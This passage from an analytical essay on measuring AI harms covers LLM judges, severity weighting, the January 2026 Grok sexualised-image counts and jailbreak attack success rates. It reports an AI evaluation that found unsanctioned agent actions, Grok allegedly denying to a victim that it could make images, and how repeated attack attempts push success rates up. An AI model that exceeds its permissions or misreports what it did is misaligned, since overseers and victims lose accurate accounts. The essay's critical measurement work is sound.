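The workshops also revealed why participants disagreed, which an agreement statistic omits. Some participants disliked seeing only traditional clothes because it made Pakistan look backward, while another thought images should show how most women dress. They all understood the pictures but disagreed about whether to counter a stereotype or aim for realism, so more training for annotators would not remove the difference.

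Someone who read the agoraphobia case in a similar way would ask what a list of dangers means to a person who is afraid of the street. They might report that the model treated a symptom as a request for information. A developer could act on that finding, whereas a harm rate would show only that something was wrong with some share of the answers.

Thick readings have their own weaknesses. Qadri and colleagues admit that the method takes time and is hard to scale, and they do not claim that their five categories hold elsewhere. They studied cultural representation rather than harm in general. Some participants could explain their unease only by saying that an image had a certain "vibe", a judgment that may be right but that others cannot easily check.

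### Better definitions and measured disagreement

Defenders of counting can fairly reply that the study's design made disagreement likely. Li and colleagues chose borderline requests, recruited people from an online panel, and told them to follow their own values. A careful testing team would write a definition and train its coders until they applied it the same way. Many cases are also easy to judge. As a check, the study included three plainly harmful requests and three plainly benign ones, and the same raters gave the two groups average scores of 92 and 7 out of 100.

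A definition can also include context. Two coders could apply the rule "advises a user to stop a medicine that the user has said is prescribed" in the same way to the case of the man with epilepsy, as long as they can see his earlier messages. The second premise is therefore too strong if it means that every output needs open-ended interpretation. Often the judge needs only a few facts about the context, and a good rule can specify them in advance.

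But coders can agree on a count that isn't a valid measure of harm. Two coders who searched for the word "hibiscus", the irrelevant definition used earlier, would agree perfectly. Testers can also raise agreement by dropping the categories that coders dispute. In the disability test, these would be pity and erasure, so the count would become more reliable by leaving out some of the harms that disabled people had asked the researchers to include.

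Testers could instead publish the disagreement among judges, for example by reporting how many objected to each output. Li and colleagues show that the differences between people are partly systematic. When they gave GPT-4.1 one person's ratings of 100 requests, it predicted that person's ratings of 50 other requests with an average error of about 20 points out of 100. When they gave it ratings averaged over everyone, the error was about 25 points. If the differences had been random noise, the personal ratings should not have helped.

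A distribution of ratings is more informative than a single label, but it omits the objectors' reasons and doesn't determine whose objections should count. If ten people out of a hundred object to a picture, they may be the ten who paid least attention or the only ten who belong to the group it depicts. Background data on the raters could show which is the case, but someone would still have to decide how much weight to give a small group's objection.

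### Language models as interpreters

If language models could produce thick descriptions, interpretation might take almost as little work as counting. In *Meaning Is Not A Metric*, Kommers, Antoniak and colleagues (2025) propose a way to do this based on qualitative coding. In qualitative coding, a researcher writes a code, which describes a sign in detail, such as the way enraged people use punctuation, and research assistants score each text from 0 to 3 for how strongly the sign is present. Under the proposal, a model would write a suitable code for each new situation and apply it, and professional coders would check a subset of the material. Kommers and colleagues do not report an experiment, and they warn that such a system could apply one culture's standards everywhere while making this harder to notice.

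In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) had five language models write one-sentence interpretations of 712 excerpts from interviews with eight mathematics teachers. Four trained people then rated a sample of 60 interpretations from 1 to 5, with three of them rating each one. The models' average scores ranged from 4.1 to 4.9 for coherence, but only from 3.3 to 3.8 for accuracy and from 3.0 to 3.5 for preserving nuance. The models wrote clear sentences more reliably than they captured what the teachers meant.

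A single human rater's scores had a reliability of only about 0.5 on each criterion, where 1 is perfect, while the average of three raters' scores reached 0.74 to 0.78. One person's reading of a transcript is therefore a weak standard for judging a model.

Han and colleagues also had another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, evaluate the interpretations. It gave all five models higher average scores than people did, by about 0.9 points on the five-point scale. It ranked the models in roughly the same order as people did, but with only five models the correlation of 0.60 could easily be due to chance. Han and colleagues suggest using such a judge to eliminate the weakest models, since it placed the same two at the bottom as people did. A random ranking would do the same one time in ten. One of the two models also often stopped in the middle of a sentence, which can be noticed without any interpretive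 skill.

Individual excerpts show that the model judge penalised a sound inference and rewarded an unsupported one that stayed close to the topic. In one excerpt, an interviewer exclaimed, "Right, right, oh my god, that's a lot", and a model wrote that the interviewer was astonished. Human raters gave this 4.89 on average, but the judge gave it 2 for faithfulness because the speaker had not explicitly stated any astonishment. In another, the speaker said little more than "for math teacher. Yeah, okay", and a model reported that the speaker was describing extensive experience as an educator. Human raters gave this 2.22, but the judge gave it full marks.

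A judge with these habits might well approve the list of dangers that a model wrote for a user afraid to go outside, because the list answers the question as asked. It is uncertain whether current models would do the same, because Han and colleagues studied interviews about teaching and used a judge that newer models have replaced. Anyone who wants a model to interpret harmful outputs should test it on transcripts that people have already interpreted and compare the verdicts case by case. If the model is too strict with some transcripts and too lenient with others, its average can match the human average even though many of its verdicts are wrong.

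## Adding up unequal events

The third premise is that adding up outputs judged harmful treats unequal cases as equal, even if judges agree on every label. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Those totals would fit ten runs with about two actions each, or nine runs with one action and one run with ten. They would also be the same whether the system had only glanced at files it had no permission to open, or one of the 19 actions had wiped a company's only copy of its accounts. Readers need to know what the actions were to judge how much the figure matters.

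Social scientists debated totals like this one decades before anyone tested a chatbot. Their objections went well beyond the fact that some cases are worse than others, but the main critics also acknowledged that counting has considerable merit.

### Unlike events in one category

In the early 1960s, sociologists often used police and court statistics to test theories about why people break rules. Robert Merton, for example, attributed deviant behaviour to the gap between the goals a culture prescribes and people's means of reaching them, and proposed testing this by comparing rates of deviance between groups. Kitsuse and Cicourel (1963), in *Una nota sobre los usos de las estadísticas oficiales*, a Spanish translation of their article in *Social Problems*, objected that such comparisons confuse behaviour with record-keeping. Explaining why a boy breaks a window does not explain why neighbours,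 police officers and court staff treat it as vandalism and record it. Since the recording produces the rate, Kitsuse and Cicourel proposed treating rates as evidence about the organisations that compile them.

They pointed out that police labels such as "incorrigible" or "vandal" are vague enough to cover many kinds of behaviour with different causes. Two young people can also behave the same way and only one of them be put in the category. Prosecutors blur the categories further when they reduce a charge because the evidence is weak, while telling the defence lawyer that the defendant seems a decent person.

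Cicourel had preliminary figures from two communities in southern California, each with about 100,000 people. Community A had a slightly larger population and a higher rate of adult crime. Yet in November 1962 it had 3,200 confirmed or suspected juvenile cases, while Community B had about 8,000. Community A had two officers working on juvenile justice and Community B had five, so both had about 1,600 cases per officer. The totals alone don't show whether having more officers led to more recorded cases or having more young offenders led Community B to hire more officers.

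Kitsuse and Cicourel accepted official statistics as a record of how many people an organisation had processed and under what label. That record matters because a convicted person can go to prison, while someone merely known to the police remains free. They also said that deviant behaviour is real and that its causes are a proper subject of research. On their view, a rate of harmful answers would be evidence about what a company's rules forbid and how its judges apply them. To learn what the answers had in common, if anything, someone would have to examine the individual answers.

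### Turning differences into amounts

A category with clear and consistent rules can still combine things that people regard as different in kind. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Mitchell Stevens argued in 1998 that commensuration, which means measuring different things with a common metric, turns differences of kind into differences of amount. They added that people then easily lose sight of whatever the metric leaves out.

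Espeland studied a proposed dam in Arizona that would have flooded the reservation of a Yavapai community. Officials compared the possible plans by scoring their costs and benefits, including the effects on residents. Many Yavapai objected to the comparison itself. They regarded the land as part of who they were, not as something with a price, so a higher valuation would not have answered their objection. A girl from the school in Almendralejo might likewise object to a total that adds the images of her to rude jokes, however much weight the images are given.

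Espeland and Stevens (2008) returned to the subject in *A Sociology of Quantification* and complained that sociologists had mostly ignored it. Berman and Hirschman (2018) judged in *The Sociology of Quantification* that this had clearly changed. Espeland and Stevens also called for an ethics of numbers, a proposal that makes sense only if people will keep producing them.

In his 1995 book *Trust in Numbers*, the historian Theodore Porter argued that officials adopt strict rules of calculation when outsiders distrust them. Engineers in the US Army Corps, for example, developed their methods of cost-benefit analysis under pressure from railways, electricity companies and rival agencies that opposed their projects. A figure that follows from a public rule seems to depend little on who calculated it, so strangers can accept it without trusting that person. Porter valued such rules because they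 restrain favouritism. But they also limit the judgement of experts who can see that two cases with the same score are not alike.

AI developers are in a similar position to those engineers. An outsider has little reason to accept a company's assurance that its staff read the transcripts and found nothing alarming, but a rival laboratory can try to reproduce a percentage on a published test. Critics who want developers to read more cases need to explain why anyone should believe what those readers report.

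In *The Seductions of Quantification* (2016), the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry studied how international organisations measure human rights, violence against women and sex trafficking. She described experts building indicators from the categories and data they already had, even where those fitted local conditions badly. Governments that read the results cannot see these choices. One of her cases was the US State Department's yearly grading of countries on their efforts against trafficking. The grades depend partly on the number of prosecutions, which measures court activity more directly than it measures how many people traffickers exploit. Merry accepted that campaigners need figures and that figures can show how widespread a problem is when individual stories cannot, but she wanted people to use them together with qualitative accounts.

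In *Quantification, Lived Experience, and AI Bioethics*, Long calls it "ethical substitution" when people stop treating a score as a partial aid to judgment and start treating it as the thing it measures. Long's main example is the AI-written summary of a patient's medical record. A summary can get the diagnoses, drugs and dates right but hide a disagreement about what happened, and later readers who never met the patient will rely on it anyway. Long says the argument is not against measurement, since standard indicators can reveal harmful differences between hospitals on a scale that stories cannot.

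### When a total becomes a target

People also change what they do because someone is counting. The psychologist Donald Campbell argued in the 1970s that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the greater the pressure to corrupt it, and the more likely it is to distort the process it is meant to monitor. In one of his examples, school test scores may be good evidence of what pupils know when teachers aim at general competence, but they lose that value when teachers aim at raising the scores. He was a leading advocate of quantitative experiments in social policy, and his warning was about using an indicator to reward and punish.

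Writing about monetary policy in 1975, Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once the authorities rely on it for control. This can happen without dishonesty, because the regularity depended on how people behaved before the policy gave them a reason to change. His observation does not apply to measures that nobody uses for control.

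Sociologists call the general phenomenon reactivity. Espeland and Michael Sauder found it among American law schools. Some schools responded to a published ranking by moving applicants with weak test scores into part-time programmes, which the ranking did not count. In *Islands of Qualities in an Ocean of Quantification* (Ossandón, Espeland and Sauder, 2021), the two researchers consider what their work might mean for people who have to deal with rankings.

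An unweighted total of harmful outputs gives teams a reason to fix the easiest failures first, even when others are more severe. If a model gives 90 mildly harmful answers and 10 severely harmful ones on a test, and preventing a severe answer takes ten times as much work as preventing a mild one, a team that has to lower the total quickly will start with the mild answers. It can then accurately report a 90% fall in harmful answers while all ten severe ones remain.

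### What a severe case is worth

The main remedy, which few safety benchmarks attempt, is to give worse cases more weight. Call the model with 90 mild and 10 severe answers System A. On the same 1,000 requests, System B gives 190 mild and 2 severe ones. System B has the higher count, 192 against 100. If one severe case counts for as much as $w$ mild ones, System A is worse when

$$90+10w>190+2w,\quad\text{that is, when } w>12.5.$$

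| Weight of a severe case | Total for System A | Total for System B | Worse system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 192 | B |
| 5 | 140 | 200 | B |
| 12.5 | 215 | 215 | Equal |
| 20 | 290 | 230 | A |
| 100 | 1,090 | 390 | A |

Two people could read all 292 harmful answers, agree on how to classify each one, and still rank the systems differently because one thinks a severe case is ten times as bad as a mild one and the other thinks it is twenty times as bad. Reading the answers would help them choose a weight, since it is hard to say how much worse "severe" is than "mild" without knowing what happened. But the choice is still a value judgment, and even an analyst who refuses to assign weights has to make a value judgment before recommending either system.

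Some philosophers would reject every row of the table. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) describes the view that certain values, such as liberty and equality, cannot be reduced to a common measure. If that is true of a loss of privacy and a broken leg, then no number of privacy losses equals one broken leg, and a better estimate of $w$ would not help in adding them up.

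That objection matters less when the ranking doesn't depend on the weight. A System C with 200 mild and 12 severe answers is worse than System A for any positive $w$, because it has more answers of both kinds. More generally, if one system has at least as many cases as another at or above every level of severity, its total can't be smaller under any set of weights that rises with severity. Readers can check for this if testers publish the number of cases at each level. Where the ranking does depend on the weight, testers can publish the break-even figure, here 12.5, and let readers decide whether the weight should be above or below it.

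### Weights from sentencing guidelines

Criminologists have put more work into severity weights than AI researchers have. Lawrence Sherman, Peter Neyroud and Eleanor Neyroud published the Cambridge Crime Harm Index in 2016 as an alternative to adding up recorded crimes. They weighted each crime by the days in prison that sentencing guidelines in England and Wales give as the starting point for an offender without previous convictions. In their original weights, a murder counts for 5,475 days, a rape for 1,825 and a robbery for 365. The total harm is the sum of the weights of all the crimes.

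A murder therefore counts for as much as 15 robberies, and a rape for as much as 5. A town with 90 robberies and 10 murders has a higher total than a town with 190 robberies and 2 murders, equal to 240 robberies against 220. If the murders were rapes instead, the second town would have the higher total, 200 against 140. Anyone who thinks the town with ten rapes had the worse year gives rape more weight than the index does, and more accurate crime records would not settle which weight is right.

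Sherman and his co-authors defended their source for the weights because a public body sets the guidelines through a democratic process, everyone can apply the same figures, and using them costs very little. These are substantial advantages over weights that a researcher invents. Like the advantages Porter saw in cost-benefit rules, they help outsiders accept the result.

Because the weights are based on sentences, they reflect how blameworthy an offender is as well as how much harm he did. An attempted murder that injures nobody can lead to a long prison term, while a careless driver who kills someone usually receives a much shorter one. Weighting reduces the problem of adding unequal events, but the problem persists within each type of crime because every crime of that type has the same starting point. A robbery in which a boy pushes someone and takes their phone has the same weight as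 one that leaves a shopkeeper afraid to go back to work.

The UK's Office for National Statistics bases its weights on the sentences that courts actually impose. These reflect more of the detail of real cases, but a change in sentencing habits can change the weights even if the crimes are just as harmful as before. Any index with large weights is also sensitive to rare events. One additional murder raises a small town's total as much as 15 additional robberies would, which can be enough to reverse the town's trend for the year.

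An AI harm index would have fewer existing weights to draw on. Many harmful outputs break no criminal law, including the pitying answers that disabled annotators objected to, and no court has said how many such answers equal one dangerous medical error. Testers could ask a panel to set the weights, but people who disagree about whether an output is harmful will probably also disagree about how harmful it is.

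### Ranks that look like amounts

It is easier to ask people only to put harms in order of severity. Many incident databases record severity as a level, such as minor, moderate or severe, and then number the levels. Raters never said how far apart the levels are, which is easy to forget once the levels have numbers. Similarly, finishing positions in a race show the order of the runners but not the time between them.

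This is why nobody can safely add such numbers. Suppose raters put the mild answers of Systems A and B at level 1 and the severe ones at level 5. The sums are 140 for System A and 200 for System B, so System B looks worse. If the database had numbered the same two levels 1 and 20, the sums would be 290 and 230, and System A would look worse. Both numberings fit the raters' only claim, that severe is worse than mild. Anyone who adds the levels is therefore choosing how much weight to give severe answers without saying so. Averages have the same problem because they start with a sum.

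Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, tried to respect this limit. They used the MIT AI Incident Tracker, which adds severity ratings to publicly reported incidents. Their copy contained 1,498 incidents, each rated from 0 to 5 for ten kinds of harm. Each kind had separate ratings for direct, indirect and inferred harm, which makes 30 ratings per incident. An incident that harmed warehouse workers was rated 2 for direct physical harm, and one that harmed the passengers and crew of an aeroplane was rated 4. In a bare count, each counts as one of the 314 incidents in the category for system safety, failures and limitations.

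Giudici and colleagues say that the ratings do not justify treating the distances between levels as equal. They begin with a score called AIH, which is the area under a curve formed from each level's rank and the share of incidents up to that level. For direct harm, malicious content has the highest score (0.3588) and environmental harm the lowest (0.2499).

The equal distances return in this calculation, however. With six levels and straight lines between the points of the curve, the area is

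$$\text{AIH}=\frac{\bar r+0.5}{6},$$

where $\bar r$ is the ordinary average of the ratings. A category in which every incident has a rating of 1 would score 0.25, almost exactly the figure for environmental harm. The score for malicious content corresponds to an average rating of about 1.65. Ranking the categories by AIH is therefore the same as ranking them by average rating, which is what a method for ranks was supposed to avoid.

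Giudici and colleagues did not add the ratings in their main analysis. For each kind of harm, they counted the incidents at each level from 1 to 5, separately for direct, indirect and inferred harm, and measured how unevenly the incidents were distributed over the five levels. Their method builds on the Lorenz curve, which economists use to show how unevenly a population shares its income, and on the Gini index, which reduces that unevenness to one number. A Lorenz zonoid extends the curve to several quantities at once.

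This method ignores both the order of the levels and the distances between them. The index is as high when all the incidents are at level 1 as when they are all at level 5. Environmental harm, whose incidents are bunched at the bottom of the scale, has the highest value on one of the two main indices. That value is 0.4612, and the formula would give about 0.4619 to a category with every incident at a single level. The other main index ranks the ten kinds of harm in exactly the reverse order of their direct AIH scores, so the kind with the lowest severity ratings comes first and malicious content comes last.

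Giudici and colleagues warn that a high value does not by itself indicate greater severity, and they recommend considering the AIH scores too. But they also suggest that the kinds of harm with the highest values may deserve closer examination when people decide what to tackle. There may be good reasons to examine environmental harm, but a concentration of low ratings is not a good reason. For direct financial harm, they report that 1,166 of the 1,498 incidents are rated 1 and only 10 are rated 5. These two counts are easier to act on than either index, because someone can look up the ten incidents rated 5.

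### Looking at the worst cases

Because averages can conceal rare disasters, financial analysts use conditional value at risk, the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases. Applying it to Systems A and B changes the comparison. The worst 5% of each system's 1,000 answers is 50 answers. System A's 50 are 10 severe and 40 mild answers, for a total of $10w+40$, and System B's are 2 severe and 48 mild, for a total of $2w+48$. By this measure, System A is worse whenever a severe answer counts for more than a mild one.

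The threshold fell from 12.5 to 1 because the calculation ignores most of System B's mild answers. Widening the calculation to the worst 20% would include every harmful answer from both systems and restore the threshold of 12.5. An analyst who looks only at the worst cases therefore needs less agreement about $w$ but has to decide how many cases to look at, which is also a judgment about how much mild harm matters.

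Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026), in *SHARP*, applied this approach to eleven language models in January 2026. They gave each model the same 901 prompts on socially sensitive subjects. Three language models, two of which were also among the eleven, judged every response for bias, unfairness, ethical faults and unreliable claims, and the researchers converted the judgments into four scores $h_i$ between 0 and 1. They combined the four into a single score and took a logarithm:

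$$H=1-\prod_i(1-h_i),\qquad L=-\log(1-H).$$

Abhishek and colleagues also add a tiny constant inside the logarithm so that it always has a value. A response that scores 0.5 for bias, 0.5 for unfairness and 0 for the rest has $H=0.75$ and $L\approx1.39$. The logarithm gives much more weight to the highest scores. Raising $H$ by 10%, from 0.90 to 0.99, doubles $L$ from about 2.3 to 4.6. For each model, they report the average of $L$ over all prompts and over the worst 5%.

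They argue that averages conceal large differences in the worst cases. In their clearest example, which compares two older models, Gemini 1.5 Pro has a slightly higher average than Claude 3.5 Sonnet (0.463 against 0.449) but a lower figure for the worst 5% (3.499 against 3.782). Someone who cared most about rare, serious failures would choose a different model from someone who looked at the average.

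That is the only pair whose order differs between the two figures. The other models are in the same order on both, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 (the safest) to Llama 3.1 405B (the least safe). Where two models' averages are within 10% of each other, their worst-case figures differ by about 13% at most. The published model averages therefore don't show the more than twofold difference in the worst cases that Abhishek and colleagues also say can occur between models with similar averages. Looking at the worst cases is a sound precaution, but it hardly changed the ranking on these prompts.

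The scores also illustrate the trouble with averaging ranks. Abhishek and colleagues describe $H$ and $L$ as meaningful in their order, not as calibrated probabilities of harm, yet they average them. Both scores put a model's responses in the same order, so the worst 5% are the same responses on either. For those responses, Qwen3-235B has a slightly worse average than Gemini 2.5 Pro on $L$ (3.895 against 3.868) and a slightly better one on $H$ (0.967 against 0.971), so which model looks worse depends on the score used. The differences are tiny, and Abhishek and colleagues warn that closely ranked models may be statistically indistinguishable.

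The researchers do not claim that the scores estimate real-world harm, and they note that a model can earn a low score by refusing or deflecting instead of answering well. Two of the three judges also scored their own responses, although the researchers hid which model had written each one. A person could check some of the scoring directly, since the worst 5% of 901 responses is only about 45 per model.

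## The Grok image counts of January 2026

On 22 January 2026, two organisations published counts of sexualised images that Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, had posted on Musk's social network X. The totals put millions of unequal events into one category. Journalists, regulators and victims' lawyers documented the same episode in other ways, so the totals can be compared with evidence about individual people.

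In late December 2025, X introduced a feature that let users edit images on the platform, including images other people had posted, according to Mondaq's legal summary *A Grok And A Hard Place*. Users could also send requests to Grok's account, which posted the results publicly. On 31 December, Musk shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini, and requests rose sharply. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. In many cases, users had asked Grok to undress women and children in real photographs.

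X limited image creation to paying users around 8 January. About a week later it announced that Grok's account would no longer make images of real people in revealing clothing. Neither restriction stopped Grok's separate app and website from making sexual images in private.

### Three ways of counting

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, took a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images. With help from an AI tool, it classed 12,995 as sexualised, including 101 that seemed to show children. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the Center's table, which scales these figures up to 3,002,712 sexualised images, including 23,338 of children.

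Conger and colleagues at The New York Times used two AI models to analyse 525,000 images. One model detected women, and the other classified images as sexual or not. The reporters checked a selection by hand and estimated that at least 41% of the 4.4 million images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

The research organisation AI Forensics had already published a smaller count on 5 January. Its *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) reports that 53% of more than 20,000 images showed people in "minimal attire".

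| | The Center | The New York Times | AI Forensics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 11 days from 29 December | 31 December to 8 January | 25 December to 1 January |
| Images examined | 20,000, at random | 525,000, from 1 to 7 January | More than 20,000 |
| People counted | Anyone | Women | Anyone |
| What qualified | Sexual positions or situations, underwear, swimwear or similar clothing, sexual fluids | Whatever the second model classed as sexual | "Minimal attire" |
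| Share of images | 65% | At least 41% | 53% |

Chance in drawing the sample explains very little of the difference between the two main totals. If a share $p$ of $n$ randomly chosen images meets the definition, and there are $N$ images altogether, the 95% margin of error on the scaled-up number is

$$1.96\,N\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For the Center's main figure, $N$ is about 4.62 million, $n$ is 20,000 and $p$ is 0.65. This gives a margin of about 30,600 either way and a range of 2.97 to 3.03 million. For the images of children, $p$ is 0.00505 and the margin is about 4,500, for a range of roughly 18,800 to 27,900. This margin is 19% of the estimate, compared with 1% for the main figure, because the estimate depends on only 101 images in the sample.

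The two main totals are 1.2 million apart, about 40 times the larger margin of error. The Center's period covered only about 200,000 more images, so roughly a million of the gap must come from other differences, such as what each organisation counted, how well its tools applied the definition, and how cautiously it counted.

One difference is that the Times counted only women. The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* attributes to the Center a figure of almost two million images of women, which would be about 43% of the total. AI Forensics found that 81% of the images with people in minimal attire showed women, so these also made up 43% of all its images. Both shares are close to the Times's 41%, so most of the gap may come from the other counts including men. This explanation is tentative because the periods differ and the table in The Decoder has no line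 for women.

Swimwear could matter nearly as much. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* quotes the Center's definition, which includes any photorealistic image of "a person in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing". Musk's picture of himself in a bikini would qualify if it looked like a photograph. If a fifth of the 12,995 images qualified only because of swimwear, leaving them out would lower the total by 600,000, about 20 times the sampling margin.

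The figures for children are even easier to misread because the two groups counted different things. AI Forensics reports that 2% of its images showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger, in any clothing, and some of these people may have been adults. The Center's 0.5% includes only sexualised images of people who were clearly under 18. Applying the 2% to all 4.6 million images would give about 92,000 images of young people, but that would not be an estimate of abuse.

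The margins of error also leave out the judge's mistakes, which matter most when a category is rare. If the Center had wrongly flagged one image in every thousand in its sample, about 20 of the 101 would be mistakes and the estimate would fall to about 18,700. Counting any children it missed would raise the estimate. Researchers could normally check for both kinds of mistake by looking at the images, but the Independent reports that the Center took steps to avoid viewing child sexual abuse material.

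### Real people and consent

The Center acknowledged a larger gap in its evidence, which was that it hadn't analysed the prompts or the original images. It therefore couldn't tell how many images were edits of existing pictures and how many Grok had created from text alone. It also couldn't tell whether an edited picture was already sexualised before the edit, or whether the people shown had consented.

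Who was harmed depends on these facts. A stranger's edit of a woman's holiday photograph may look exactly like a picture she requested herself, or like a picture of someone who doesn't exist. The Center's count alone is compatible with almost any number of non-consensual images of real people, up to 3 million.

A lawsuit filed in January shows that a stricter definition of "sexualised" would not solve this problem. According to *Breaking Down a Class Action Lawsuit Filed Over Grok 'Undressing' Controversy* (Hendrix, 2026), a South Carolina woman whom the complaint calls Jane Doe posted a photograph of herself fully clothed on 2 January. The next day she found that Grok had posted a version showing her in a revealing bikini. Excluding swimwear from the definition to make the count more credible might well exclude her picture too. The picture was harmful because of how it differed from the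 original and because she had not agreed to the change.

Some later accounts filled in missing facts without evidence. The OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors*, an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, puts the number of "non-consensual sexualized images" at around 3 million. The OECD cautions that the monitor's information does not represent its official views. The entry's classification of the episode as an incident is probably correct, because that requires only some harm, and there is good evidence that many people had not consented. But nobody had measured how many of the 3 million images were non-consensual.

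People made similar changes when they repeated the figures. heise's *Analyses* describes both totals as counts of "sexualized deepfakes", although the Center could not tell which images were edits of real people. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) writes that Grok generated at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material. The Center's figure was an estimate that sampling error alone could have made several thousand too high, and its definition included images of children in swimwear, which may or may not meet a legal definition of abuse material. In Adcock and Collier's terms, these writers applied the same scores to a different concept.

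### What only a count could show

The counts showed that Grok's output of images had risen fourteenfold in nine days and that about two-thirds of the images met a broad definition of sexualised. A hundred testimonies would have shown that Grok's images had humiliated a hundred people, but not the scale of the output.

That conclusion holds even with little information about consent. Conger and colleagues compare the episode with Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake images of real people, which hosted 43,000 sexual videos at its peak in 2023. If only one in 50 of the Center's images was a non-consensual edit of a real person, that would still be about 60,000 images, made in 11 days. The comparison is rough, since a still image may do less harm than a video. The forum's videos depicted 3,800 people, an average of about 11 videos each, but neither main Grok estimate includes the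 number of people depicted.

Engadget reports that 29% of the sexualised images of children in the Center's sample were still on X on 15 January. Even after X removed a post, people could still open the image through its direct URL.

The two large estimates' influence on regulators is less clear, because several had acted before 22 January. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January, according to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*, and opened its investigation a week later in response to reports of illegal images. Canada's privacy commissioner began an investigation on 15 January, by which time X had introduced both of its restrictions. The two large estimates came too late to influence these decisions, though the AI Forensics count could have contributed to them.

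The European Commission opened formal proceedings on 26 January, four days after the estimates appeared. The Commission said that the risks "seem to have materialised" and had exposed people in the EU to serious harm, according to a statement quoted in Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026). The estimates may have influenced the decision to open proceedings, but the timing doesn't prove it. Doe's lawyers cite both estimates in her complaint to show that her experience was part of something much larger.

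### What victims and investigators added

Doe's complaint says she panicked at the thought that people would believe she had taken the picture herself, and worried that her employer or colleagues would see it. The image carried no label saying that AI had made it. It remained visible for three days, and more than a hundred people viewed it. She says that X refused to remove it, and that when she complained to Grok, it generated replies denying that it could make or edit images. A count of images includes none of this, although details such as the number of viewers and the days before removal would be easy to count if X released the data.

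The totals omit other victims. Three teenagers from Tennessee sued xAI in March 2026 over sexual images and videos that someone had made from yearbook and social media pictures of them and at least 18 others. According to SFist's *Teens Sue xAI, Allege Grok Was Used to Create Sexualized Deepfakes* (2026), they allege that he used another company's app, which ran on Grok, and that people traded the images on Discord and Telegram for more abuse material. Police later arrested him. Like the girls in Almendralejo, the teenagers were harmed by a system they had not used. Neither estimate included the images, because Grok's account had not posted them on X.

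*Dark web users cite Grok as tool for making 'criminal imagery'* (Internet Watch Foundation, 2026) describes images that analysts at the foundation, a British organisation that works against child sexual abuse online, found on a dark web forum. The images included topless pictures of girls and appeared more extreme than those reported on X. The analysts could judge that the images were criminal, but they had only the forum users' word that Grok had made them.

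In June 2026, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada found that X and xAI had not obtained valid consent to use people's personal information for sexualised deepfakes, and that a reasonable person would not consider that use appropriate. X disagreed and said that it had taken all reasonable steps to prevent misuse, according to Mondaq. BetaKit's *Elon Musk’s X continues to violate Canadian privacy law with Grok deepfakes* reports that xAI agreed to independent audits but refused to suspend its image generator pending proof that its safeguards worked.

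The finding applies to the companies' conduct towards identifiable people, so it doesn't establish how many of the 3 million images showed such people. The commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, said that Grok had at one point generated more than 6,000 sexualised images an hour. The Center's estimate averages about 11,400 an hour over the 11 days. The two figures probably rest on different definitions or sets of images, and using them together to describe a trend would be misleading.

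Other official inquiries had reached no such finding by late 2026. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on 14 October, shows that the regulator had narrowed its case to X's duties on illegal content and was still gathering evidence. Barmann's *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images* (2026) reports that the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, now xAI's parent company, in November. Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk's Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026) describes an allegation about Grok's design, which a count of images cannot confirm or refute.

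The victims' accounts are also limited as evidence, because complaints contain one side's allegations and lawyers have good reason to choose clients whose stories are clear and sympathetic. Fear also affects who comes forward. Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says* reports that in July 2026 a federal judge in California allowed a group of women suing xAI to remain anonymous, finding it reasonable for them to fear threats and retaliation. Women with the same fears but no lawyer may never describe what happened to them, so the known cases cannot show how common Doe's experience was.

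## Comparing AI systems by their rates of harmful answers and refusals

The Grok counts described one system and were alarming even without a comparison. But a parent choosing a chatbot, or a regulator deciding which company to investigate first, needs to compare systems. Testers usually run the same kind of test on several systems and publish each one's rate of harmful answers or refusals. The fourth premise is that counts also change for reasons other than harm. In tests, the main reasons are how many attempts the testers allow, which requests they choose and how often their judge is wrong.

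Chouldechova and colleagues compare the problem with a clinical trial. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40% on the standard one. A doctor who concludes from the higher rate that the new treatment is better is assuming that the result will hold for future patients and that three-year survival matters more than side effects or cost. If the researchers had measured survival after two years in one group and three in the other, enrolling more patients would not have made the comparison valid.

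Chouldechova and colleagues therefore set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The estimands have to be comparable, which two-year and three-year survival are not, and the reported rates have to be valid measurements of those estimands. To make an estimand precise, testers need to state which responses count as a success for the attacker, which requests the rate is meant to cover, and what the attacker knows and may do. The researchers call such a statement a probabilistic threat model. They found that published definitions of the rate were often ambiguous, and that the accompanying code often left out the calculation.

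### The number of tries

An attack success rate sounds like the share of attacks that succeed. It is usually the share of harmful requests for which the attacker eventually got what he wanted, and testers differ in how many attempts they give him. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the probability of at least one success in $K$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

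With $p=0.01$ and $K=392$, this is 0.98. A request that fails 99 times in 100 becomes an almost certain success.

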